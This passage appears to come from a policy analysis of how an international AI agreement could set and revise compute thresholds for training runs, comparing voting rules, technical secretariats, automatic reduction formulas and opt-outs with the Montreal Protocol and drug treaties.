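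The Montreal Protocol's double majority could reduce that problem. In an agreement with 150 members, ten of which have large AI developers, a change would need 100 votes, including at least six of the ten and 71 of the other 140. The United States and China could still both be outvoted. Weighting votes by computing power would protect the largest user, but Barnett notes that most AI chips are in American data centres. Weighted voting would therefore give the United States a veto but not China, which would have little reason to sign.

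An independent secretariat would have the most information. The technical body MIRI proposes would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so it could measure algorithmic progress directly, while researchers today have to infer it from published scores. Better measurements would also be useful beyond setting thresholds. Tadepalli asks whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or researchers, and finds that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the answer, more than his other five inputs combined.

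The argument against a secretariat is that it would answer to the states it restrains. A Director-General who halted a country's largest training projects without a vote would need protection from that country, but no government would give up all control over the post.

Scholefield and colleagues would let a network of national AI safety institutes set and revise a compute threshold and decide how to count the compute, because they consider the network best placed to do so. The British and American institutes have already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But a dispute between institutes would be a dispute between governments, and the proposal gives no rule for settling it. Membership is also uneven. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote in 2025, China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work.

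The scientific panel on AI that UN members promised in their 2024 Global Digital Compact would have the broadest membership. The dispute over the IAEA's annexes showed that many governments distrust lists written by the leading powers, and they might accept figures from a panel that includes their own scientists. But a body that reports to the whole world is unlikely to see unreleased models or secret training methods, which determine where a threshold should be. The panel should therefore not set the threshold, but it could publish a yearly estimate of algorithmic progress for others to act on, much as the Montreal panels do for the ozone layer.

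An automatic formula would change the threshold without a new decision each time, so no member could block a step. For instance, the parties could agree to divide the 10²⁴ threshold by three every year, making it 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. The Montreal parties did something close to this in 2007, when they fixed their steps for ending HCFCs up to 2030. This also meant manufacturers knew what to expect.

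A formula would set the wrong threshold if its estimate of progress were wrong. If methods improved sixfold a year, the largest legal run after two years would match a run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, four times the intended limit. If they improved by only 50% a year, the threshold would be four times too strict by then. The formula also could not keep cutting thresholds indefinitely. MIRI's monitored threshold is about a week's work for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and four yearly cuts by a factor of three would reduce that to about two hours on the same chips, so inspectors would have to approve a great many harmless experiments.

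Linking the formula to measured progress would make it more accurate on average but easier to set off by mistake. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests a method for detecting a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations with moderately noisy data, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months, but when nothing had changed, it still reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. On real data it found a 1.95-fold increase in speed from April 2024, which an automatic rule using the method's twofold alarm threshold would have missed. Its results could justify calling a meeting, but they are not reliable enough to change a treaty limit.

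The formula would be most useful as a default. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, the old text stays when members disagree. With scheduled cuts, the threshold keeps falling until members agree to stop it, so a government that wants to prevent tightening has to persuade the others.

### Different rules for tightening and loosening

When a threshold bans training, setting it too high can do more lasting harm than setting it too low. A threshold that is too low for six months delays developers by six months, but one that is too high may result in a dangerous model that exists permanently. This is an argument for letting a few actors lower a threshold while requiring broad agreement to raise it. MIRI's draft uses the same formal procedure for both. An agreement could instead let the technical body's proposal to lower a threshold stand unless the United States and China both objected, and require both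 countries to agree to an increase.

The drug treaties support the opposite conclusion, but a government that opposed the 2020 cannabis decision lost little because it could keep its own ban. If a government opposes a higher compute threshold, it can hold its own companies to the old one, but it remains exposed to the models that others train.

Under such a rule, each cut would be easy to make and hard to reverse, so a government that expected to disagree with later cuts might refuse to join. A country whose companies had just finished a large training run could also abuse the rule, because it would lose little by lowering the threshold for everyone else. A limit on the size of each cut would reduce both risks. If lowering a threshold by more than a factor of three in a year required consensus, cuts made without it would do little more than keep pace with the slower estimates of progress.

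The case for unequal rules is much weaker for thresholds that only trigger testing or reporting. A company that has escaped reporting duties for a year can usually still be made to report, and unnecessary duties burden small developers most.

Expiry dates make a cut to a threshold easier to accept, because the states that opposed it know it will end. But if renewal needs consensus, a state that dislikes the cut can block renewal and wait for it to expire, which would take only thirty days under MIRI's draft. The state would gain less by waiting if the threshold then moved to the figure on a published schedule instead of returning to its old level. The parties could also let a wider body without vetoes decide on renewals, though the two largest powers would resist that for the same reasons they want a council.

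An emergency power raises a problem that was smaller for the chemical and drug treaties. To justify a sudden cut in the threshold, the Director-General would have to show that someone had found a much more efficient training method. Publishing the evidence would spread the method, and showing it only to American and Chinese officials would give it to the two governments most able to use it. If the evidence stayed secret, a country would be asked to stop its largest projects on trust. A small team of inspectors from both countries could check the claim and report only the size of the efficiency gain, although officials on both sides would surely press their own inspectors for more.

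An opt-out from a ban on training largely defeats the ban, since a model trained in a state that opted out can spread to all the others. The 1971 drug convention allows a narrower opt-out, in which the state must still apply a minimum set of controls. An AI agreement could likewise let a state that rejected a lower threshold keep the old one, if it reported every training run between the two and admitted inspectors. That might keep a major power in the monitoring system when it would otherwise leave. But its rivals would see it training models that they had forbidden their own companies to train, and they would probably claim the same exemption within months.
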